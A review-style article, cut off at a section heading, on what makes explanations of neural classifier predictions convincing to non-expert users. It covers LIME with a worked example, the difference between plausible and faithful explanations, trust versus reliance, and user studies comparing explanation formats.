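# What makes an explanation of a neural classifier's prediction convincing to non-expert users

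## What is explained, to whom, and what makes an explanation good

A neural classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters and plant-identification apps often use one. The program runs a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a set of examples and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to reduce the errors. The trained classifier can be very accurate, but a person who opens its file finds only these numbers, with no explanation of its predictions.

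Developers often show a prediction with an explanation of it. It is easy to confuse three separate questions: whether people accept the explanation, whether it is true of the model, and whether the model works on new data.

Suppose a pizza chain wants to sort customer reviews into complaints and praise. Staff label 2,000 old reviews, train a classifier on 1,600 of them and keep back 400. The classifier labels 95% of those 400 correctly, which is its held-out accuracy. But the oven at the Leeds branch was broken during the months when the reviews came in, so nearly every review that mentions Leeds is a complaint. Training favours any pattern that lowers the error, so the classifier learns to treat the word "Leeds" as a sign of a complaint. The held-out reviews come from the same months and contain the same pattern, so the 95% accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The classifier generalises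 well to other reviews from those months but badly to reviews from the following year, when the branch has a new oven and happy Leeds customers' reviews are still labelled as complaints. "Leeds" is a shortcut feature, which means it goes with the right label in the training data but not in general.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the real case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Fewer asthmatic patients in the records had died because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

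The problem gets worse when examples are few. In few-shot classification, a model, usually one already trained on a lot of other data, learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples per category, which leaves hardly any for testing. If a developer can spare five, a classifier that is right only 60% of the time will get all five right about one time in thirteen (0.6⁵). An explanation may then be most of the evidence a user has.

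### Forms of explanation

Most explanations of neural classifiers are post-hoc, meaning that a procedure produces them after the fact for a model that remains unreadable. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) showed several kinds of explanation to 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers had no access to the app's models, so they used mock-ups based on existing explanation methods.

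One kind of explanation highlights features of the input. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions of the photograph that counted as evidence for "Evening Grosbeak", and the equivalent for text marks words. Another kind shows similar examples, which are training photographs that the model treats as close to the new one. Lipton describes finding these by comparing the lists of internal values that the network computes for each input. The nearest neighbours are the examples with the closest lists. A third kind lists concepts, such as a long beak, as evidence for or against the answer. Kim and colleagues also showed a hybrid that boxes parts of the user's photograph and pairs each with a matching part of a training photograph.

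The remaining common form of explanation is a written reason, usually a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations may contain information that is not in the input. In older systems, one model made the prediction and a second, trained on explanations written by people, wrote the explanation. A large language model can now do both, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it generates the explanation by the same process as the prediction, with no access to information about how it made the prediction.

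Each form of explanation leaves something out. Highlighting a bird's beak in red does not show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Sun observes that highlighting single words cannot show that two parts of a text mattered only together.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is among the best-known ways to produce highlights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and it needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It works on one prediction at a time:

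1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words; for images they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies in which some parts are switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a short linear model, a plain weighted sum over the parts, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

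The formal version is a trade-off between accuracy and brevity:

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \Bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\xi(x)$ its explanation. $f$ is the classifier, or more exactly the probability that it gives to the category in question. $G$ is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, and $g$ is one of them. $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The instruction "argmin" means: pick the $g$ for which the total is smallest. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error for the misfit,

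$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros, one for each part that is present or absent. Their penalty is blunt. It is zero for up to $K$ parts and infinite beyond that, so the explanation never has more than $K$ words.

For text, closeness depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the weight for a copy that lacks $s$ of $d$ words as

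$$\exp\left(\frac{-\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

with a bandwidth $\nu$ that the software sets to 0.25 by default. A small bandwidth makes copies with many deletions count for almost nothing.

The chain's classifier gives the review "Cold pizza, Leeds" a 0.90 probability of being a complaint. The software would draw 5,000 random copies, but three words allow only eight versions, so a calculation by hand can use each one once. The outputs below are invented, and the weights are calculated from the formula.

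| Words left in | Classifier's output | Weight | Short model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, pizza, Leeds | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| cold, Leeds | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| cold, pizza | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| pizza, Leeds | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| cold | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Leeds | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| pizza | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| none | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |

Deleting "pizza" never changes the output, so with $K = 2$ the explanation keeps "cold" and "Leeds". The eight rows then collapse into four cases: both words present (total weight 1.76), only "cold" (1.00), only "Leeds" (1.00) and neither (0.24). "Leeds" adds 0.5 to the output when "cold" is absent and 0.3 when it is present. A plain sum allows only one number per word, so it must miss somewhere, and the four misses have to make up the difference of 0.2. Least squares divides that 0.2 in inverse proportion to the weights. The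 reciprocals are 0.57, 1.00, 1.00 and 4.17, which gives misses of about 0.017, 0.030, 0.030 and 0.124. The short model comes out too high when both words or neither are present, and too low when only one is. Subtracting one case from another gives the coefficients:

$$g = 0.32 + 0.25 \cdot \text{cold} + 0.35 \cdot \text{Leeds}$$

The user sees "Leeds" marked strongly and "cold" slightly less strongly, both pointing towards "complaint". Setting $K = 1$ would shorten the explanation to "Leeds" alone but raise the weighted squared error from 0.006 to 0.057.

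The procedure has known weaknesses. The theory does not specify the bandwidth, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Repeated runs on the same input can also disagree. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists this as a documented problem, though the method remains popular. The format also cannot express some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example that no selection of patches can show why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

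Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for linear models and simple decision trees, LIME gives weight to the right words if it samples enough altered copies of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read directly and found that it recovered over 90% of the features those classifiers used, but large neural networks can't be checked this way.

### Convincing, faithful and useful

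Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible, or convincing, if people find it reasonable and are inclined to accept it. It is faithful if it correctly states what the model's prediction depended on. They add that an explanation shorter than the model loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, so faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree and judged by whether it is sufficient for a given task or kind of input.

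An explanation has what Sun calls utility if it helps someone reach a goal, such as catching the classifier's errors. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as an invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was unfaithful.

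Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but uninformative. Some classifiers have two stages, a selector that picks out words and a predictor that receives only those words, so the highlighted words are by construction what the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), that the selector could encode its decision in the pattern of highlighting, for example by marking the start of the text for one category and the end for the other. The reader would then learn nothing from the highlights, even though they were faithful. To test whether this could happen, they trained a separate model to guess such classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it reached 69% for one system. This shows that the positions carried information about the decision,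 but does not prove that the predictor used it.

Convincingness and faithfulness can therefore combine in four ways.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Convincing** | An image classifier mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one; the explanation marks the fretboard | A classifier calls a film review negative because of the word "Iran"; the explanation marks "disappointed" |
| **Unconvincing** | A classifier assigns a message to "atheism"; the explanation marks "Posting", "Host" and "Re" | The explanation marks random punctuation that played no part in the prediction |

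The guitar example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to explain a prediction by a Google image network. The prediction was wrong, but a fretboard is a reasonable feature to rely on, and they argue that the explanation therefore raises trust in the network. How faithful the explanation is depends on how well LIME's simple model fits the network. The film review is an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper. The reviewer found a film about Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The model labels the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. However, its highlights imitate those made by people, who avoid giving a nationality as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader therefore takes the error for an innocent misreading of that word and doesn't learn of the bias.

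An explanation that looks absurd can be an accurate report of a bad model, so a reader who rejects it as silly may be making a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of internet discussions, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions looked absurd because the classifier was relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

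*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls plausibility a pitfall because scores that reward agreement with human expectations penalise a method for correctly revealing a mechanism nobody expected. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning unless they already know that reasoning, in which case they would not need the explanation.

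In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should not pursue plausibility at all. People explain things to teach, to check someone's reasoning, to assign blame and to justify a decision, among other purposes. Justification serves the person explaining, while the listener wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded of it. If a developer optimises a system to persuade, its objective diverges from the user's, most of all when the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because an error with a persuasive explanation is closer to a lie than to a mistake. In the earlier paper, they imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst possible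 outcome.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes that explanations that make sense in users' own setting may help them more than exhaustive algorithmic detail. Its interviewees found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples. But one expert in the study warned that in critical medical uses, a false explanation could do more harm.

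The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a true account can also use plain words and a familiar setting, which make it easier to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg object when someone chooses the content of an explanation because readers will accept it. Herrewijnen and colleagues take a middle position. They want explanations that people can act on, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

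### Trust, reliance and what accuracy leaves open

A convincing explanation is usually meant to produce trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction, which is willingness to act on it, from trust in a model, which is the expectation that it will behave reasonably once in use. The pizza chain's manager can agree that "Cold pizza, Leeds" is plainly a complaint and still refuse to install the classifier. For trust in a model, Ribeiro and colleagues propose explaining a varied selection of predictions, because a single one covers too little of what the model does.

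The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude researchers measure with questionnaires, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe. It cites work in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. One measure of reliance is how far people move towards advice. Someone who estimates a price at 100, gets a suggestion of 200 from the system and settles on 150 has moved half the way. Studies often use "trust" for both the attitude and the behaviour. An experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews measured trust as the share of cases in which participants followed the machine, while one on university admissions measured it with a survey scale.

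More reliance is not always better, either. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) use "overtrust" for relying on a system when it is wrong and "disuse" for ignoring it when it is right. An explanation that makes people follow every prediction more readily would reduce disuse but worsen overtrust. Visser and colleagues find that much of the field aims at reducing disuse and neglects overtrust.

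Lipton asks what trust is supposed to add. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it, and explanations serve no purpose. He considers several replies. A person might feel more at ease with a model that they understand. The test data might also differ from the conditions in which the model will be used, as with the asthma patients, so accuracy on that data may not predict how well the model will perform. It may also matter which cases a model gets right. Handing over control loses nothing if the model errs only where people do too, but someone should supervise it if it errs on cases that people find easy.

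*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) describes a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the model does well on one group of cases and badly on another, the user can tell when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper also distinguishes warranted trust, which the model or prediction deserves, from unwarranted trust, which a persuasive explanation can create.

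This answer sets a demanding standard, because the explanation has to contain information about where the model fails and the user has to be able to recognise it.

### Who counts as a non-expert

That second condition depends on the user. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to the label "layperson" because it lumps together people as different as doctors and their patients, neither of whom builds models. They instead describe people by three kinds of knowledge: formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) and personal (from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the data's subject matter, or the wider social setting in which someone uses the system.

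For judging explanations, the distinction between expertise in machine learning and expertise in the subject matter matters most. Kim and colleagues classified their 20 bird-app users by both kinds of expertise. Two knew a great deal about birds and little about AI, two were the reverse, and three knew little about either. Two participants did not know that the app used AI.

Ignorance of the subject and ignorance of machine learning have different effects. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a reader without medical training while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Knowledge of machine learning would not help that reader much, but it would introduce the idea of a shortcut feature, a pattern in the training data that might not hold elsewhere. The pizza chain's manager needs some of both kinds of knowledge. Someone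 who remembers the broken oven may find it reasonable that "Leeds" counts towards a complaint. Only someone who also knows about the new oven, and knows that the classifier does not account for it, will see the problem.

Studies of "users" differ in how much their participants know about machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers for one test of LIME who had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. For another test, which used photographs of huskies and wolves, they chose graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Results from the graduate students do not necessarily apply to the crowd workers.

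## What lay people say they find convincing

The most direct way to find out which explanations convince people is to show them some and ask. Psychologists did this before anyone tried it with classifiers, in experiments involving alien diseases and can openers. People probably judge a heatmap or a highlighted review in the same way.

### Simple causes and the feeling of understanding

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors on an alien planet and choose the most satisfying explanation for a patient's two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. Of the students given this choice, 96% picked the single disease over the pair. That may have been good reasoning. The students did not know how common the diseases were, and if all three are equally rare, a patient is less likely to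 have two of them than one.

A second experiment, with 144 students, supplied the missing numbers. In its most extreme version, the single disease affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, while the other two affected 610 and 620. If the diseases strike independently, about 67% of aliens have both of the common ones (610/750 × 620/750) and 7% have the rare one. The pair is ten times as likely, but more than a third of the students given these numbers chose the single disease.

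The students were not ignoring the numbers. Fewer of them chose the single disease as it became less likely, and across the eight versions of the problem their choices roughly followed a rule:

$$\frac{\text{share choosing one disease}}{\text{share choosing two}} \approx 4 \times \frac{P(\text{the one disease})}{P(\text{both of the others})}$$

The simple explanation started with a fourfold advantage (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). When the pair was twice as likely, the rule therefore gives 4 × ½ = 2, or two students choosing the single disease for every one choosing the pair. Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, since 69% of the students solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication. Whichever explanation they chose, about half the students justified it by its probability. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity as a clue to truth when they have no clear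 information about probability. In a last experiment, people stopped preferring the simple explanation once the numbers made it clear that the complex one was more likely.

Users of a classifier rarely get numbers like that. LIME's one-word explanation of "Cold pizza, Leeds" is simpler than its two-word explanation but imitates the classifier less closely. A reader who sees only the word "Leeds" can't tell that the two-word explanation matches the classifier better.

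But people do not always prefer fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which the preference was strongest in cases like Treda's, with two separate effects to explain. It was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and even explanations that merely added an empty label for the thing to be explained. The preference for more causes contradicts Lombrozo's earlier result, but the preference for longer explanations does not, because Lombrozo counted causes rather than words and a long explanation can name a single cause.

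People who rate explanations are often asked how well they now understand something, and they judge this badly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil showed this. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote out the workings step by step, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. An explanation of a classifier is about a mechanism, so the feeling of having understood it is unreliable. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people trust a source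 and mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one, and includes AI answers among the sources that could encourage this.

Irrelevant material can also make an explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or bad explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the phenomenon. Each kind came with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. The first of three experiments used 81 novices. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying and had no effect on good ones, and students in an introductory neuroscience course showed the same effect. Follow-up work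 found that neither extra length nor jargon accounted for it. These experiments did not test heatmaps, so it is a guess that a technical-looking overlay on a photograph has a similar effect.

### "Why this and not that?"

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) summarises Miller's review of work in philosophy, psychology and social science. Miller concluded that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. He also found that they want a few selected causes instead of the full list, and that they think about causes by imagining what would have happened if something had been different.

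Suppose a bird app identifies a yellow bird as an Evening Grosbeak when the user expected an American Goldfinch. A heatmap that highlights the yellow feathers helps little, because both birds have them. The explanation needs to mention the grosbeak's massive bill, which the goldfinch lacks. This problem hardly arises when a classifier has only two categories. If it labels text as "complaint" or "praise", any word that counts towards one also counts against the other.

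Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation that researchers often conflate. A contrastive explanation answers "why not the other outcome?", while a counterfactual one answers "what would have to change to get it?". A rejected loan applicant might ask either question, and each would need a different answer.

People don't always like explanations that contrast one category with others, and may rate them poorly because they show where a classifier is weak. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and others with 1,150 players of an online game in which a computer guesses what the player is drawing. Players who were shown similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparisons with drawings from other categories did not reliably have this effect,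 because they exposed the system's limits and sometimes confused people.

### Examples, highlights and rules

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared six explanation methods with 455 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw an input, the classifier's prediction and two explanations, and picked the better explanation. The researchers ran separate studies for four neural classifiers, one each for small photographs, tweets, recordings of single spoken words, and heartbeat traces. They discarded workers who answered implausibly fast or failed too many check questions, which left 4,970 answers.

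The similar examples were the training examples closest to the new input, based on the values in the network's last convolutional layer (a late stage of its image processing). The other five methods (Grad-CAM++, plain saliency maps, SHAP, Anchor and LIME) all marked parts of the input. Grad-CAM++ produces a smooth heatmap, while a plain saliency map marks the individual pixels to which the output is most sensitive. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the parts. Anchor looks for an if-then rule, a few parts whose presence is nearly enough to determine the prediction.

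The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won. The researchers compared each method with every other method equally often, so a score of 50% means that people were indifferent on average. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
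| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Plain saliency map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

Lay people preferred similar examples by a wide margin for everything except tweets. Jeyakumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the matches. For a photograph of a ship, the software usually found other ships of about the same size, facing the same way. For a tweet, it often found others that seemed unrelated. LIME did well on tweets because it coloured individual words as positive or negative, and readers would mostly have agreed with its choices.

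Some of the gap may come from how the researchers displayed each method's explanations. Jeyakumar and colleagues used a method's own display if it had one and drew the rest themselves. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the study, asked whether SHAP would have scored better with a higher-resolution overlay. The researchers present the scores as a measure of what appeals to people without machine learning knowledge, not as a ranking of the methods' merits.

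Jin and colleagues studied preferences in more depth but with far fewer people. In 2019 they recruited 32 adults in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, none with technical knowledge of AI. The interviews averaged a little over an hour and covered four imagined situations: selling a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and studying for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. Only the last two involve classification. Each situation had several purposes, such as deciding whether to trust the system or resolving a disagreement with it. The interviewer laid out printed cards showing twelve kinds of information and asked the participant to select, rank and combine the useful ones for each purpose. Participants could also alter the cards or draw their own.

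Feature importance scores, shown as a bar chart or as colour on an image, were among the favourites. Participants chose them on 143 of 248 occasions, and everyone understood them without help. Participants understood explanations that used similar examples just as easily. A 33-year-old woman had doubted a high diabetes prediction until she read about a patient much like herself, which she said "kind of got me in the gut".

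Jeyakumar's results for photographs suggested that examples would beat highlights more clearly than they did. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. People can compare two pictures of ships at a glance, but to compare one patient with another they have to read a medical record, and one participant objected to that. A bar labelled "blood sugar" takes a second to read. In both studies people favoured whatever they could take in quickly, and which type of explanation that was depended on the data.

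The less familiar forms did worse. Some participants liked written if-then rules, and one compared them to a human explanation, but others thought they were instructions that programmers had typed into the system. Several people found decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, logical, but others were confused by even a tree with two questions. Counterfactual examples, which show how the input would have to change to get a different prediction, appealed to people who wanted to raise the price of their house. In the bird task, however, one participant feared that seeing two nearly identical birds side by side would make them remember the wrong one.

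Explanation formats that were easy to understand also led people into mistakes. Nobody had complained that one chart was unclear, but after it showed that body weight mattered more than exercise to the predicted risk of diabetes, one participant planned to change what she ate and worry less about the gym. She took the factors that influenced the prediction to be causes of diabetes. Jin and colleagues therefore advise designers to warn users about this misreading.

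### Agreement with the reader's own reasons

Participants in the Vancouver interviews often used the importance scores to see whether the system matched their own views. One said they would "compare with my own judgment". This check is reasonable if the person knows the subject, but it also makes an explanation more convincing when it repeats what the person already believed.

Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that the highlighting methods lost votes because they sometimes marked parts of the input that people did not expect. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, a heatmap might mark the surrounding sky as the main evidence, while a person would point to the aeroplane. The methods sometimes marked stretches without speech in the sound recordings, and flat sections between beats in the heartbeat traces. Like the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier, these highlights may have accurately reflected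 a bad model, but the workers could not tell. The researchers did not test their explanation by comparing votes for expected and unexpected highlights, so it remains an interpretation of the results.

In the interviews, some participants said that if a system contradicted them with high certainty, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong. Others wanted to look at similar cases before changing their minds. So people may want no explanation, or only reassurance, when a prediction matches what they expected. When it doesn't, they want reasons to choose between the system's answer and their own, which a display doesn't provide just by looking familiar.

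### Short or detailed?

The evidence on length is mixed. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) reports a survey of 58 people about explanations of everyday software, not of classifiers. They preferred short texts with a moderate amount of detail, and those who knew an app well wanted about as much detail as those who didn't. In the Vancouver interviews, long rules quickly lost their appeal, but one participant complained that a short rule about a bird "could apply to so many other birds". Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Narayanan and others in which 600 crowd workers read sets of rules. Nearly every kind of added complexity slowed the readers down, but extra rules and new features slowed them much more than repeated features did.

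A rating study of written explanations helps to sort this out, because it asked separately whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it was convincing. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, built a system that explains a photo classifier in prose. It works in steps:

1. A standard method traces the prediction backwards through the network and picks the ten internal units, or neurons, that influenced it most.
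2. A second program finds the training images that excite each of these neurons and writes a phrase for what they have in common, such as "gushes of water".
3. The system notes where in the photograph each neuron responded.
4. A large language model turns this list into a few sentences.

For a picture of a lake, the resulting paragraph stated that the model had detected water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways at the bottom. The researchers compared these texts with the output of two older systems. SAT captions images, and NLX-GPT answers questions about an image and gives a short reason for each answer.

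Ten people rated the texts from 1 to 5. Five were non-experts hired online and five had published research on explainable AI. Each rated 30 pairs of an image and an explanation. The averages were:

| Scale and raters | SAT caption | NLX-GPT | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand, non-experts | 3.70 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Easy to understand, experts | 4.94 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Convincing, non-experts | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.70 |
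| Convincing, experts | 2.16 | 2.28 | 3.44 |

Both groups found the short captions easiest to understand but least convincing. The new system's much longer texts were harder to follow but more convincing. Studies that measure clarity will therefore tend to favour short explanations, while those that measure how convincing an explanation is may favour detailed ones. However, the captions also differed from the longer texts in that they only described the picture and gave no reason for the classification, so they might have been unconvincing at any length.

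The non-experts were also hard to convince, giving even the best system an average rating of 2.70, below the middle of the scale. The experts' average was 3.44, which suggests that researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to what the public will accept. With only five people in each group, the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

### A system that learns what persuades

If preferences vary from person to person, a system could learn them. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes one such system, Ardent, which records only what people do after seeing an explanation, not how they rate it.

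The person first gives an answer and the classifier then proposes its own. If the person isn't persuaded, Ardent shows one explanation after another until he or she settles on a final answer. It assumes that each explanation shifts the person's confidence like this:

$$b_{t+1}(a) \propto b_t(a)\, q(e_t, x, a)$$

Here $b_t(a)$ is the person's confidence in answer $a$ before seeing explanation $t$, $x$ is the input, $e_t$ is the method that produced the explanation, and $q$ is the explanation's persuasive force towards $a$. The sign $\propto$ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In one of the simulations, a doctor is split 50–50 on whether to treat a patient, and one explanation has a force of 10 towards treatment and 1 against. Multiplying each force by 0.5 gives 5 and 0.5, so the doctor's confidence in treatment rises to 91% after rescaling.

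Ardent cannot observe $q$, so it keeps a large collection of guesses about it and gives more weight to those that would have predicted the person's past answers. For each new input, it draws one guess from the collection and orders the explanations by how strongly, according to that guess, they would push the person towards the classifier's answer. Because the draw is random, Ardent occasionally tries explanations it has little data on.

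Ardent aims to maximise how often a person adopts the classifier's answer, which is close to the pursuit of plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about systems that deliberately overstate their confidence. As a safeguard, they restrict Ardent to established explanation methods, which they hope will expose a nonsensical prediction.

Researchers tested Ardent on 32 volunteers from their own institution, who classified 70 small, blurry photographs chosen because people and networks often get them wrong. The classifier was right on only half of them. Ardent could draw on five explanation methods, including similar examples and highlighted pixels. One group used Ardent, and another saw the same explanations in random order. Each member of a third group saw only the method they had picked as their favourite after a demonstration at the start.

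| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50.0% |
| People alone (first answers, all groups) | 72.5% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with their chosen favourite | 75.7% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

If the volunteers had simply obeyed the classifier, their accuracy would have fallen towards 50%. It rose instead, so they must have accepted the classifier's answer mainly when it was right. Unlike many users, they could look at the photograph again and see whether "truck" made sense. A patient can't check an unfamiliar diagnosis that way, and the experiment gives no reason to think that Ardent would be as harmless in that situation.

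For anyone who relies on ratings, the most interesting result is that people who saw only the explanation they had asked for did no better than people who saw a random sequence. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that people may not know which explanations will help them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random group could click through several kinds of explanation and the other group had only one. With ten or eleven people in each group, a few observant volunteers could also have shifted the averages.

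### What a rater cannot see

The cards in the Vancouver interviews had no working system behind them. Jin and colleagues, who were testing formats, had picked the features by hand and filled in the charts with placeholder content. Even so, one participant said the importance scores gave "the behind the scenes", and another said the card "tells me why". People can evidently feel that they have seen a system's reasoning when no system produced the explanation.

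Wojciechowski and colleagues also note that one of their own scales, which asked how much insight the text gave into the classifier's decision, measures only whether people believed they understood how the model worked. They had to test separately whether the explanations were true of the classifier. In one test, helpers read each explanation and covered the parts of the photograph that it mentioned, up to half of the image. This changed the classifier's prediction in 88% of cases with the new system's explanations, 60% with NLX-GPT's and 50% with the captions. In another test, helpers used the explanation to choose up to five neurons from a list, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The prediction changed in 66% of cases with the new system's explanations, compared with about 20% for each of the other two.

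The most convincing explanations here were also the most faithful, but ratings could not have shown that they were faithful. Another result suggests that raters may not care much about accuracy even when they can check it. The researchers gave raters both the text and the list of facts the language model had worked from. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with an open model, Llama 3, the raters found significantly more invented and missing details, but their overall scores did not change.

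Ratings are even less informative about generalisation. Two classifiers might label the same aeroplane photographs correctly, one by the shape of the wings and the other by the blue sky behind them. Both may well offer other aeroplanes in blue skies as similar examples, so a rater would have no reason to prefer either, even though only the first will recognise an aeroplane parked in a hangar. A heatmap over the sky could make the problem visible, but Jeyakumar and colleagues believe people voted against that kind of explanation.

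## Experiments that vary the truth of the explanation and the accuracy of the model

Raters usually don't know whether an explanation is true or whether the classifier is accurate, but experimenters can set both in advance and observe how people respond. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) built three classifiers of very different accuracy and showed each one's predictions with faithful highlights, random highlights or none.

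### Nine versions of a moderation tool

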